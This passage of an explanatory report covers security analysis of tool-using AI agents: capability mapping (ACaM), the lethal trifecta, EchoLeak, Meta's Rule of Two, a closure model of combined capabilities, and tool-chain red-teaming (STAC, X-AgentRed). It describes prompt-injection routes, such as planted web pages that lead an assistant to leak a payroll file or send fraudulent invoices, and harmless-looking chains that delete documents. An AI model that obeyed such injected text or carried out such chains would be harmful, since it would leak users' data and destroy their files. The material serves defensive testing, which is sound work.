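| Interaction with the model | 2 | Whether behaviour depends on a privilege level; whether untrusted data can enter the agent's memory |

Every property except the output label has the value yes, no or unknown. Using the same 19 properties for every agent makes agents comparable, but a fixed list can't cover everything, so a language model also proposes extra properties for each agent. In the example, it proposes a "relay" property, which records whether a secret passes between the tools through shared memory.

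### Who decides what

Static analysis fills in every value that can be determined from the code, and ACaM locks those values. For example, `get_news` reads a variable labelled secret, so its "reads secrets" value is yes.

Other values depend on what the code is for. A program that checks `user.role` before acting may be enforcing privileges, whereas one that checks `user.lang` is probably choosing a language. Static analysis can't tell them apart, so ACaM uses the language model to set these values. The model considers one component at a time and can't change a locked value. It classifies `get_news` as not leaking the token, because the news service needs the token to authenticate the request. Its answer for `sync_prefs` has to be conditional, since syncing preferences is harmless unless another tool has put a secret in `STATE`.

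ACaM then resolves these conditions by passing facts between components.

| Component | Property | Value from the component alone | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_news` | Reads a secret | Yes | Yes |
| `get_news` | May leak a secret | No | No |
| `get_news` | Takes part in a relay | No, unless `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | Yes |
| `sync_prefs` | Reads a secret | No, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | Yes |
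| `sync_prefs` | May leak a secret | No, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | Yes |
| `sync_prefs` | Takes part in a relay | No, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | Yes |

`get_news` does write a secret to `STATE`, so all three values for `sync_prefs` become yes. Now that `sync_prefs` may leak a secret, the remaining condition for `get_news` also holds. ACaM repeats this in rounds until a round changes nothing, then marks any condition still open as unknown. The process always ends because the number of values is finite and a settled value never changes.

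An analyst can search the finished graph for dangerous patterns, such as a route from a secret to an outside destination. In this example, the search finds a route for the token from its environment variable to `get_news`, into `STATE`, through `sync_prefs` and out to the preferences server. Neither tool can send the token along this whole route alone, which is why the theory of combined capabilities matters for larger sets of tools.

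### How accurate the list is

To measure accuracy, Santra and colleagues annotated 24 agents by hand with the right answers. Ten were real agents, and the other 14 were copies of them in which the team had planted leaks without changing the tools' descriptions.

Their main measure is *macro-F1*. *Precision* is the share of the answers given that are right, and *recall* is the share of the right answers that the method finds. F1 combines them:

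F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 calculates this separately for each value, such as yes, no or unknown, and takes the average. Rare values therefore count as much as common ones, and a method can't score well by answering "no" to everything. ACaM scored 98.3%. Its static analysis alone scored 93.4%, and language models alone scored 81.4%, even though Santra and colleagues counted only the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from static analysis. Adding the language model helped more on agents with planted leaks (from 92.3% to 99.3%) than on unmodified ones (from 94.4% to 97.3%).

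A second test, on the 14 altered agents, measured whether ACaM could reconstruct a leak from start to finish. Santra and colleagues broke each leak into seven facts, including which secret leaves, which function reads it, the order of the calls and how the secret gets out. They gave a method one point for each correct fact and half a point for each partly correct one, then divided the total by seven. Six correct facts and one partly correct one would score 0.929.

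ACaM averaged 0.980. The best alternative, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from the source code, averaged 0.903. Language models were good at naming the secret and the exit, but they failed to give the full order of calls between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

These scores probably overstate ACaM's performance somewhat, because its developers chose the 19 properties, planted the leaks and wrote the answer key. Performance also varied, with one unmodified agent scoring only 88.7%.

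### What it found in real agents

Santra and colleagues then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents from public code repositories, including the 10 they had annotated. The agents had about six tools each. This time there was no list of known vulnerabilities to compare against, so the results need more interpretation.

ACaM found 123 paths of critical severity. Of these, 107 could let someone run code of their choice, and 16 exposed credentials. Santra and colleagues reviewed all 123 by hand and confirmed that each path exists in the code, but something outside the code might still stop an attacker from using it.

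There were also about 1,800 less severe paths, too many to review by hand, so a separate AI agent judged them one at a time against written criteria. It accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium-severity ones. These rates could mean that ACaM rarely raises false alarms, or that the checker accepts paths it should reject. The checker ran on the same language model that ACaM used by default, so the two may also make the same mistakes. Of these paths, 1,692 were routes for prompt injection through content that a tool reads. Almost any agent that reads outside text has such routes. The office assistant has them through `search_mail` and `fetch_page`.

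The strongest evidence is ten working exploits against nine of the agents. Santra and colleagues ran them on local copies with made-up data, and six achieved arbitrary code execution. All ten worked when the agents used a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has much more safety training, blocked crude attempts but not subtler ones, and nobody tried the exploits on stronger models. Two would work with any model, because the agent loaded a tampered file at startup and ran the attacker's code before the model made any decision. Santra and colleagues chose which findings to exploit, so the ten don't show what share of the other paths an attacker could use.

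### Where the method falls short

ACaM needs source code, which so far has to be in Python. It can't analyse the internals of a remote service, code that changes itself after deployment, or deliberately obscured code. When it can't resolve something, it records "unknown" instead of "safe", so a team should treat every unknown as a possible capability until someone has checked it.

This caution doesn't cover files whose paths a program builds while it is running, because ACaM can't tell which file the program will open. It labels such reads internal, since labelling them all secret would produce too many false alarms. The office assistant's `read_file` opens whatever document the employee or the model specifies, so ACaM would label all its reads internal. ACaM's search for leaks starts from secrets, so it could miss the route from the payroll file to `send_mail`. The team would have to label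 the file store as secret themselves.

In other respects, ACaM tends to report too much. It can't predict which tools the model will call, so it assumes that any untrusted text reaching the model could affect every tool the model can use. It also treats data as untrusted even after code has cleaned it, because whether the cleaning works depends on where the data goes next.

The 43 agents produced over 1,900 paths, an average of about 45 each. Related software in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) flagged 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 agent projects, or more than 350 per project. Few teams could fix all of these, but some paths share a cause. In one of the agents that Santra and colleagues exploited, five entry points led to the same unprotected code interpreter, so securing the interpreter would close all five. Grouping paths by where they end is therefore an easy way to shorten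 the list. Ranking the rest by likely harm requires returning to the misuse question.

An ACaM analysis took about a minute and cost $0.77 per agent on average, so a team could repeat it whenever a tool changes.

### When the code is closed

Suppose the company buys its mail search from a vendor that runs the software on its own machines, so nobody at the company can read the code. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes a method that still works in this case. The method starts from *assets*, the things that need protection. The paper identifies eight types in AI systems: inputs, outputs, details that accompany outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, the model's parameters, its design and training settings, the criteria for testing or monitoring it, and the results of those tests.

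For each asset, the analyst records how much control an attacker could gain, using nine levels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call these levels "capabilities", referring to the attacker's capabilities rather than the system's.

- *Reading:* an attacker may be able to inspect the whole asset, inspect part of it, infer something about it indirectly, or merely monitor when it is in use.
- *Writing:* an attacker may be able to make any change, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly, or contribute to it, which means adding data without seeing the rest.
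- *Availability:* an attacker may be able to withhold the asset from others.

An attacker needs only "contribute" access for prompt injection. For example, a stranger who emails an employee can add text to what the model reads without seeing anything else in the mailbox.

For a closed component, the analyst writes down what an attacker might already control and justifies any limit on that assumption. The justification might be a record of how the vendor built it, the vendor's reputation, or the scrutiny a widely used product has received. The entries for the mail search might look like this.

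| Asset | Possible attacker | Level of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the model reads | Anyone who writes to an employee | Contribute | The mailbox accepts messages from strangers |
| The tool's description | Someone who breaks into the vendor | Make any change | The vendor supplies the description |
| The mailbox | Someone who breaks into the vendor | Inspect | The vendor's machines must read mail to search it |
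| The model's parameters | Someone who breaks into the vendor | None | Another company hosts the model |

The analyst then compares these entries with a library of known attacks, each broken down into the minimum control it requires. In one backdoor attack, for example, someone trains an image filter to approve any picture containing a hidden mark. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the pictures the filter later receives. If either is impossible, the attack is out of scope. The library doesn't depend on the product, so a team can reuse it. When somebody discovers a new attack, the team can check it against the system's existing entries without analysing the whole system again.

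Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate the method on a document-search system and a coding assistant but don't measure how many threats it finds or misses. Its results also depend on assumptions about the vendor, and a vendor's reputation is weak evidence for those assumptions. Li and colleagues found that 14 of 41 servers in an "official" category had code and documentation that agreed by less than 80%, a higher proportion than among servers overall.

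Limits that the company enforces itself are more dependable. If a closed tool runs on the company's own machines, the company can use a sandbox to restrict which files the tool opens and network rules to restrict where it sends data. The company can't do either on a vendor's machines, but it can still decide which mailboxes the vendor's account may open and whether that account can send or delete mail.

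## Working out what tools can do in combination

A list of what each tool can do doesn't show what the tools can do together. A model that can read mail with `search_mail` and send it with `send_mail` can forward the mailbox to someone outside the company, which neither tool can do alone. For data theft, an analyst can use a simple rule to find the dangerous combinations among five tools by hand. A formal model extends the idea to other harms and larger sets of tools.

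### Three conditions for stealing data

The rule comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- *Private data:* the agent can read information its user wants to keep confidential.
- *Outsiders' text:* an attacker can get text or images in front of the model.
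- *A way out:* the agent can send information to a place where the attacker can collect it.

The theft needs all three conditions: private data worth taking, outsiders' text through which the attacker can give the model instructions, and a way to send the data out. The table of the office assistant's tools has one column for each condition.

Willison calls email a perfect source of untrusted content, because an attacker can write to the inbox. Any web request counts as a way to send data out, as with `fetch_page` in the table.

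Sometimes one component meets all three conditions because it can read untrusted content, access private data, and send data out. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports (which anyone can file), open private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code. A server that offered both `search_mail` and `send_mail` would also meet all three conditions, although neither tool does so alone.

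Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the stolen data could leave. But a vendor can do this only for its own product, and MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, resembles the imaginary office assistant because it answers questions by retrieving material from the user's own work data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw it called EchoLeak, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

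*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of a familiar attack. The attacker gets instructions into the text that the assistant reads, which make it look up private data and put that data into the address of a link to the attacker's server. In the familiar version, the data leaves when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw, so the victim didn't have to click anything.

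SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the combination is dangerous in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers use the combination.

An analyst who checked such an assistant one part at a time could easily miss the problem. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a STRIDE review of one. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters its inputs, access controls protect the model, and the tools have permission checks. Every part passes, but an attack like EchoLeak works because each step uses a part as its designers intended. Schneider recommends keeping STRIDE and also checking every type of session for the three conditions.

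### The Rule of Two

Willison's rule is only about stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns it into a design rule that covers more kinds of harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
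- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a booking. Suppose the company gave the office assistant a tool for deleting mail. The tool returns no private data or outsiders' text and sends nothing out, so Willison's rule allows it. But an attacker could send an email telling the assistant to empty the mailbox. Under Meta's rule, the new tool has property C and `search_mail` has A and B, so the assistant shouldn't have both without supervision.

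Meta says an agent must not work autonomously if a task needs all three properties in one session. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable check. Meta concedes that approval can fail because people confirm warnings without reading them.

An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. This would help with the price comparison in which a supplier hides instructions on its website. The assistant could start with `fetch_page` and open the price page. At the first call to `search_mail` or `read_file`, the software would turn off `fetch_page`, `share_file` and `send_mail` for the rest of the session. The employee would still get the comparison, and although the hidden instructions would reach the model, the assistant would have no way to send the rival quotes to the supplier.

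In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes but later objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do harm if outsiders can direct its actions. For example, an attacker could put instructions on a web page that lead an assistant with only `fetch_page` and `send_mail` to send fraudulent invoices from the employee's account. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as granting only the permissions a task requires.

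### The closure model

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general model for harms that need several capabilities at once. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods, but a reader can check the central result in a few lines.

The model represents each capability as a point and connects the points with *rules*. Each rule has one or more conditions and produces a result only when all of them are met. For example, a travel agent's software might need a customer profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels before it can find the cheapest trip.

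The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules repeatedly:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all present, and add its result.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

The process must end, because every round except the last adds at least one capability and there are only finitely many. The analyst lists some capabilities as *forbidden*, and a set is *safe* if its closure contains none of them.

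Spera's theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *f*. Suppose *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *f*.

- cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, because the rule also needs *b*. So {*a*} is safe.
- cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, because the rule also needs *a*. So {*b*} is safe.
- cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}, because both conditions are present. So {*a*, *b*} is unsafe, which proves the theorem.

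Two sets of capabilities that are each safe can be unsafe together only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, each reachable capability would lie at the end of a chain starting from one capability in one of the sets, and that set could have reached it alone. A diagram of arrows between components can therefore fail to show the problem unless it has a way to mark arrows that are required together.

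Removing a capability never allows an extra rule to fire, so every subset of a safe set is safe. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a similar one-way result for *skills*, which are add-on packages for agents. It also shows that when two skills are safe separately, any unsafe arrangement must be one that only their combination makes possible, so vetting each skill alone can't reveal it.

### The office assistant by hand

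For the office assistant, the model has nine points: the five tools, the three conditions and the forbidden outcome, data theft. Each of the seven "yes" entries in the table of tools becomes a rule that one tool meets one condition, such as "`search_mail` gives private data". The eighth rule is that private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out together give data theft.

`read_file` and `fetch_page` are unsafe together because the combination allows data theft. In the first round, `read_file` adds private data, and `fetch_page` adds outsiders' text and a way to send data out. These are the three conditions of the eighth rule, so the second round adds data theft. The third round adds nothing.

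No single tool is unsafe, because none meets more than two conditions. Five tools form ten pairs:

| Pair | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail`, `read_file` | Yes | Yes | No | Safe |
| `search_mail`, `fetch_page` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** |
| `search_mail`, `share_file` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** |
| `search_mail`, `send_mail` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** |
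| `read_file`, `fetch_page` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unsafe** |
| `read_file`, `share_file` | Yes | No | Yes | Safe |
| `read_file`, `send_mail` | Yes | No | Yes | Safe |
| `fetch_page`, `share_file` | No | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| `fetch_page`, `send_mail` | No | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| `share_file`, `send_mail` | No | No | Yes | Safe |

If a model has both `read_file` and `fetch_page`, an attacker could plant a web page with instructions for the model to open the payroll file and then request a URL containing the salaries.

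The team also wants to know how many tools it can safely keep. A safe set must leave at least one of the three conditions unmet, so the team can find the largest safe sets by taking each condition's column in the original table and keeping every tool that doesn't meet that condition.

| Condition removed | Largest safe set | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | `fetch_page`, `share_file`, `send_mail` | Research a topic on the web and email the findings |
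| Outsiders' text | `read_file`, `share_file`, `send_mail` | Send staff documents to customers |
| A way out | `search_mail`, `read_file` | Find and summarise mail and documents |

Adding any other tool to one of these sets makes it unsafe. Of the 32 possible sets of the five tools, including the empty set, 14 are safe.

None of the three sets lets the assistant email the finance team a summary of a supplier's quote, an ordinary task that needs both `search_mail` and `send_mail`. One of Meta's suggestions is to let an agent email only trusted recipients. If the software allowed `send_mail` to reach only colleagues, the tool could no longer send data outside the company. The assistant could then keep it alongside `search_mail` and `read_file`, and send the summary.

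### Which calculations are fast

Checking one set of tools is fast, even in a large system. Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of its conditions. When a capability becomes available, the algorithm lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. A rule fires when its counter reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to

*n* + *mk*

where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of conditions in any rule. For the office assistant this is 9 + 8 × 3 = 33, which is trivial for a computer.

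A team may also want to know whether an unsafe set is *minimal*, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe. All four unsafe pairs are minimal. To check a set, a computer can calculate the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each capability removed in turn, which takes six closures for a set of five capabilities. Spera therefore appears to be mistaken in stating that deciding whether a given set is minimal is "coNP-complete", which would place it among problems with no known fast solution.

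Listing every minimal unsafe set is hard because there can be so many of them. If a harm has 20 conditions and two different tools can meet each one, choosing one tool per condition gives 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a million from only 40 tools. Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard in general, because it includes the set cover problem, a well-known hard problem of covering a list of requirements with as few items as possible.

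These difficulties hardly matter for the three-condition rule. One tool is always enough to meet each condition, so a minimal unsafe set never has more than three tools. A system with 50 tools has 20,875 sets of one, two or three tools, and a computer can check them all quickly.

A team with many tools does not have to work out what they can do in combination from scratch each time a tool changes. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases, so the team can use long-established database methods to update only the results that a change affects.

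### How common joint conditions are

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public benchmarks in which AI systems use several tools. At least one step needed several capabilities together in 47.4% of the ToolBench runs and 36.5% of the TaskBench runs, or 42.6% overall.

This figure measures how often capabilities depend on each other, not how often they cause harm. For example, booking software that needs both a price and a visa check before it reserves a flight has a joint condition, but the result is harmless. The figure suggests that a model without rules for joint conditions would misdescribe many ordinary tasks, but Spera says it doesn't show any actual safety incident.

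The measurement is fairly weak. An automatic rule identified the ToolBench dependencies, and annotators checked only a tenth of those runs by hand. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks but had no results from them yet. The original paper attributes the 42.6% to the public benchmarks and describes a live deployment study as future work, but the later Datalog paper attributes it to sessions in a telecoms deployment. The exact percentage is therefore not very reliable, though the theorem doesn't depend on it.

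### What a "safe" result depends on

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical fact is old. Logicians already knew that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces software engineering research on components that work alone but fail together back to the 1990s. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and provide algorithms for checking them.

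Someone has to supply the model's rules, perhaps with help from software that extracts capabilities from code, and one wrong entry can change the result. For example, the table assumes that staff wrote everything in the file store. If that is false, pairing `read_file` with either `share_file` or `send_mail` also becomes unsafe.

Another entry is questionable even if that assumption holds. The table correctly marks `share_file` as returning no private data, but the tool can share a file that the model has never read. An attacker who guessed the file name "payroll.xlsx" could plant a web page with instructions for the assistant to share that file with an outside address. The attack would need only `fetch_page` and `share_file`, which the calculation marked as a safe pair. The team should therefore count `share_file` as having access to private data, which makes the pair unsafe. If `send_mail`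 can attach a file by name, it needs the same correction.

*ChainCaps* (2026) describes a working software defence that attaches permissions to data and only lets them shrink as the data passes from tool to tool. It also concludes that the defence is limited in practice mainly by the accuracy of the tools' descriptions, not by the method of calculation.

A "safe" set of tools is also safe only from the harms on the forbidden list. `search_mail` alone passes the test for data theft, although it is the only tool needed for the fraud with the false bank details. The set {`read_file`, `share_file`, `send_mail`} passes too, although a dishonest employee could use it to send documents to a competitor. A team can add more harms to the list, but it has to think of them first, which often requires asking who would misuse the system.

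The model doesn't include probabilities, and it assumes that the system keeps every capability it gains. It can't directly represent software that turns off `send_mail` halfway through a session, so the team would have to calculate a separate closure for each stage.

An unsafe result also does not mean that an attack will succeed. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checked agents' skills against a rule that forbids combining file reading with outgoing network access. Skills that passed separately failed when installed together, as expected from the theorem. But in a control test, the model complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 cases. The paper concludes that the installed skills determine what is possible, while the model's disposition determines whether it happens.

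## Red-teaming chains of tool calls

The calculation with capabilities and rules identifies which of the office assistant's tools could together leak the payroll file. To find out whether the model would call those tools in that combination, the team has to run the assistant and *red-team* it, which means trying to make it cause harm so that they find its weaknesses before others do. For a system with several tools, the red team looks for harmful *tool chains*, which are sequences of calls in which one call's result makes a later call possible.

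### How a test works

A test of the office assistant has six steps.

1. *Choose the harms.* The team describes each harm so that a tester can check for it afterwards. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague, but "figures from the payroll file reach an address outside the company" is specific enough.
2. *Generate candidate chains.* In one candidate, `search_mail` finds the outside accountant's address, `read_file` opens a file and `send_mail` sends its contents.
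3. *Turn each chain into a scenario.* A scenario needs a request, a starting state and a harm to watch for. Here an employee asks the assistant to send the accountant "the March figures", and the file store holds two March files, one of them the payroll. The assistant can still do the job safely by sending the other file or asking which one the employee means.
4. *Run the scenario in a simulated environment.* The mailbox and the salaries are made up, and outgoing mail goes nowhere.
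5. *Judge the outcome.*
6. *Repeat.* The team runs each scenario several times, because the model's behaviour varies, and uses the results to choose the next scenarios.

A red-team test is easiest to judge when the harm leaves a trace. If the test's made-up payroll includes a salary that appears nowhere else, a short program can search the outgoing mail for that figure. A program can't as easily decide whether a summary made a fraudster's bank details sound confirmed, so a person or another AI model has to read the summary.

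Generating the chains gets harder as the number of tools grows. The office assistant has 125 possible sequences of three calls, while a system with 914 tools has more than 760 million. Researchers have tried two main ways of choosing which sequences to test.

### Starting from a harmful goal

In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model starts from a harmful outcome and plans two to six tool calls that lead to it. Every call except the last has to look harmless. In one example, an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old archives. Each request sounds routine, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy. A second model tries each call in the environment and repairs any that fail, so the finished set contains only chains that work. Other models write the user's messages, hold the conversation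 and judge the result.

The method first appeared in September 2025, and the researchers have since revised the paper. They produced 483 cases in 66 simulated environments for work such as banking, travel and office tasks. They tested eight models of that time, including GPT-4.1. The attacker had up to three turns to bring about the final step. On average, it succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. Magistral Small was the only model with an attack success rate below 90% after three turns, at 77.8%. It rarely refused, and Li and colleagues think it sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task.

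These rates depend on two advantages the attacker had. First, the researchers supplied a conversation in which the tested model appeared to have already carried out the earlier steps, though it hadn't. On 390 cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with this history and 72.8% when the attacker made only the final request. Second, the attacker knew which tools and data the environment contained. A team testing its own product would know this, and an insider might, but a stranger usually wouldn't.

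To test a less informed attacker, Li and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to two real MCP servers, one for files and one for a web browser. The attacker saw only the tools' specifications and had to learn everything else by using them. The attacker's success rate fell to 35.5%, or 12.5% when it improvised without building chains first. The test used only 32 tasks, which differed from the simulated ones, so the attacker's limited knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

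The researchers also tested defences that work by adding text to the agent's instructions. The table gives the attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1.

| Defence | After one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text to distinguish it from the system's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
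| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Add safety guidelines learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms against benefits helped most on the first request, but much of the gain disappeared when the attacker tried again. The learned guidelines kept more of their gain, although they came from attacks on the same environments. Each figure is from a single run, so small differences mean little. None of these defences limits what the tools can do. Li and colleagues leave such controls, including user confirmation of destructive actions, for future work. In the office assistant, the equivalent would be requiring approval for `share_file`.

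STAC always assumes that the user is the attacker. It therefore covers the employee who is leaving for a competitor, but not the supplier who plants text on a price page or the employee who innocently asks for the March figures.

### Starting from the tools

In *X-AgentRed*, published by Meta in October 2026, Jung, Wang and colleagues start from the tools instead. They were concerned that a language model asked to invent harmful chains would favour combinations familiar from its training and neglect unusual ones.

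In their method, a model reads each tool's description and lists the tool's preconditions, effects and potential harms. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient, and an account with permission to change who has access. Its effect is to give the recipient access, and its potential harm is giving access to someone who shouldn't have it. The model then compares the tools in pairs and draws an arrow from one to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. A tool that creates documents can supply the document that the sharing tool needs, so the model draws an arrow from the creation tool to the sharing tool.

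The graph had 29,367 arrows for 914 tools, about 3.5% of the possible number. To find a chain, the software picks a harm, starts at a tool that could cause it and follows arrows backwards at random. An arrow means only that one precondition can be met, so a chain found this way is a candidate for testing. It may also need other preconditions, which the scenario's starting state has to supply.

The same search works by hand on the office assistant. `share_file` needs a file name and an outside address, both of which `search_mail` can supply. `search_mail` needs a search term, such as a company's name, which `fetch_page` can supply. Reversing the order gives the chain `fetch_page`, `search_mail`, `share_file`. In a matching scenario, an employee asks the assistant to look up which firm won a contract and share the handover notes with the company's contact there. The mailbox contains two people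 with similar names, one of whom works for a rival.

If a chain caused harm in one round, the software replaces the tools that weren't essential and tries again. If something blocked a chain, it corrects the preconditions and rebuilds the earlier steps. Variations on harmful chains caused harm in 27.7% of scenarios, repaired chains in 15.5% and new random chains in 18.0%. The repaired chains had all failed before, so their successes are a gain. But the overall rate of harm did not rise steadily over the five rounds. For the model GLM-5.2, it went from 20% to 44%, then to 30%, 36% and 28%.

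Earlier work had also searched backwards from dangerous tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. It identified tools whose inputs could reach a high-risk operation, such as running code, and traced which other tools could supply those inputs. This produced 2,388 candidate chains and 365 confirmed flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Each flaw was confirmed by its observable effects, which are stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. The result supports testing tools in combination, but does not show how often ordinary use would trigger the flaws. *AgentRaft* (2026) also graphs which tools' outputs can supply data to other tools, and uses the graph to look for agents that expose more data than they should.

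### Comparing the methods

Jung and colleagues compared their method with STAC and with TRACE, which starts from a harmful task specified in advance. They simulated 30 services with 914 tools and tested four models. Each method generated 250 scenarios per model, and the table shows how many caused harm.

| Model tested | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (7.6%) | 15 (6.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
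| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (19.6%) | 35 (14.0%) | 6 (2.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 (18.0%) | 24 (9.6%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 79 (31.6%) | 31 (12.4%) | 15 (6.0%) |
| Average harm rate | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| Average tool coverage | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |

X-AgentRed found the most harmful scenarios for every model, but its lead over STAC varied widely. For Claude Opus 4.8, the lead was 1.6 percentage points. Treating the scenarios as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance could account for the lead. Chance could also account for the lead of 5.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the margin is 6.5. The lead for GLM-5.2, 19.2 points with a margin of 7.1, is much too large to be chance, and the lead for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also exceeds its margin.

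Jung and colleagues also report that X-AgentRed found harm 10.36 times as often as TRACE. That figure is the average of the ratios for four models, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.8 raises it a great deal because TRACE succeeded only once on that model. Across all four models, X-AgentRed found harm in 192 scenarios and TRACE in 27, or about seven times as many.

*Tool coverage* is the share of the 914 tools that a method used at least once. It matters because a team learns nothing about a tool that no scenario reaches. The graph probably helped X-AgentRed cover more tools, but so did its longer scenarios, which averaged 23.2 tool calls, compared with 7.8 for STAC and 3.3 for TRACE. TRACE's planned chains were designed to have only two tools each in this comparison. Even X-AgentRed left more than 500 tools unused for the average model, and tool coverage doesn't measure how many combinations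 of tools were tested.

X-AgentRed also needed fewer model calls to generate each scenario, about 22 compared with 55 for STAC and 103 for TRACE. These counts exclude the calls to run and judge the scenarios.

### Why the success rates differ so much

STAC's success rate was 91.2% in its own paper and 10.5% in Meta's comparison. Newer models might explain part of that drop, but they can't explain a similar one for TRACE, because both of its results are for the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. *TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 54% and 97% on two sets of harmful tasks against an agent running that model, while Jung and colleagues report 0.4%.

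The comparison used different rules. The tested model had to carry out STAC's chains from the beginning, without the supplied history. A scenario counted towards the score only if every user request was benign. This rule favours X-AgentRed, which assumes a well-meaning user, and disadvantages methods that start from a harmful goal. The comparison is therefore better evidence about harm to well-meaning users than about what a hostile employee could achieve.

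The simulated user also differs somewhat from an ordinary one, because after the opening request, the red-teaming software writes follow-up messages based on what the agent does until harm occurs or the turns run out. Both judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of X-AgentRed's scenarios. An employee who asks only one question would probably encounter harm at a much lower rate than the 19.2%, even in scenarios designed to be risky.

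The judges had a large effect on the results. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read each run, and a scenario counted as harmful only if both agreed. If one judge had been enough, X-AgentRed's average would have been 43.1% instead of 19.2%. For Claude Opus 4.8, at least one judge reported harm in 71 scenarios, but both did in only 19. Each judge also reported less harm than the other when the tested model came from its own company. This might be bias towards that company's models, but GPT-5.6 Sol also reported less harm than Claude Opus 5 for the other two models. Jung and colleagues inspected all 192 harmful runs and found no sign that their method had exploited flaws in the judging, but this doesn't show how many harmful runs the judges missed. STAC's results rely on a single judge, GPT-4.1, which also planned the attacks.

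In Meta's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 generated the scenarios, simulated the responses of all 30 services and was one of the four models tested. A real service might reject a call that the simulated one accepted, or the reverse. Jung and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much the counts would vary between runs. A company using this method on its own assistant will probably find useful examples of harm, but it can't treat the percentage as the rate at which its employees will encounter them.

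### What finding no harm shows

Suppose the office assistant completes 250 scenarios without causing harm. If each scenario has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of 250 clean results is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The team can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1.2%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the same formula and mentions a shortcut, the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of trials. The shortcut also gives 1.2% here.

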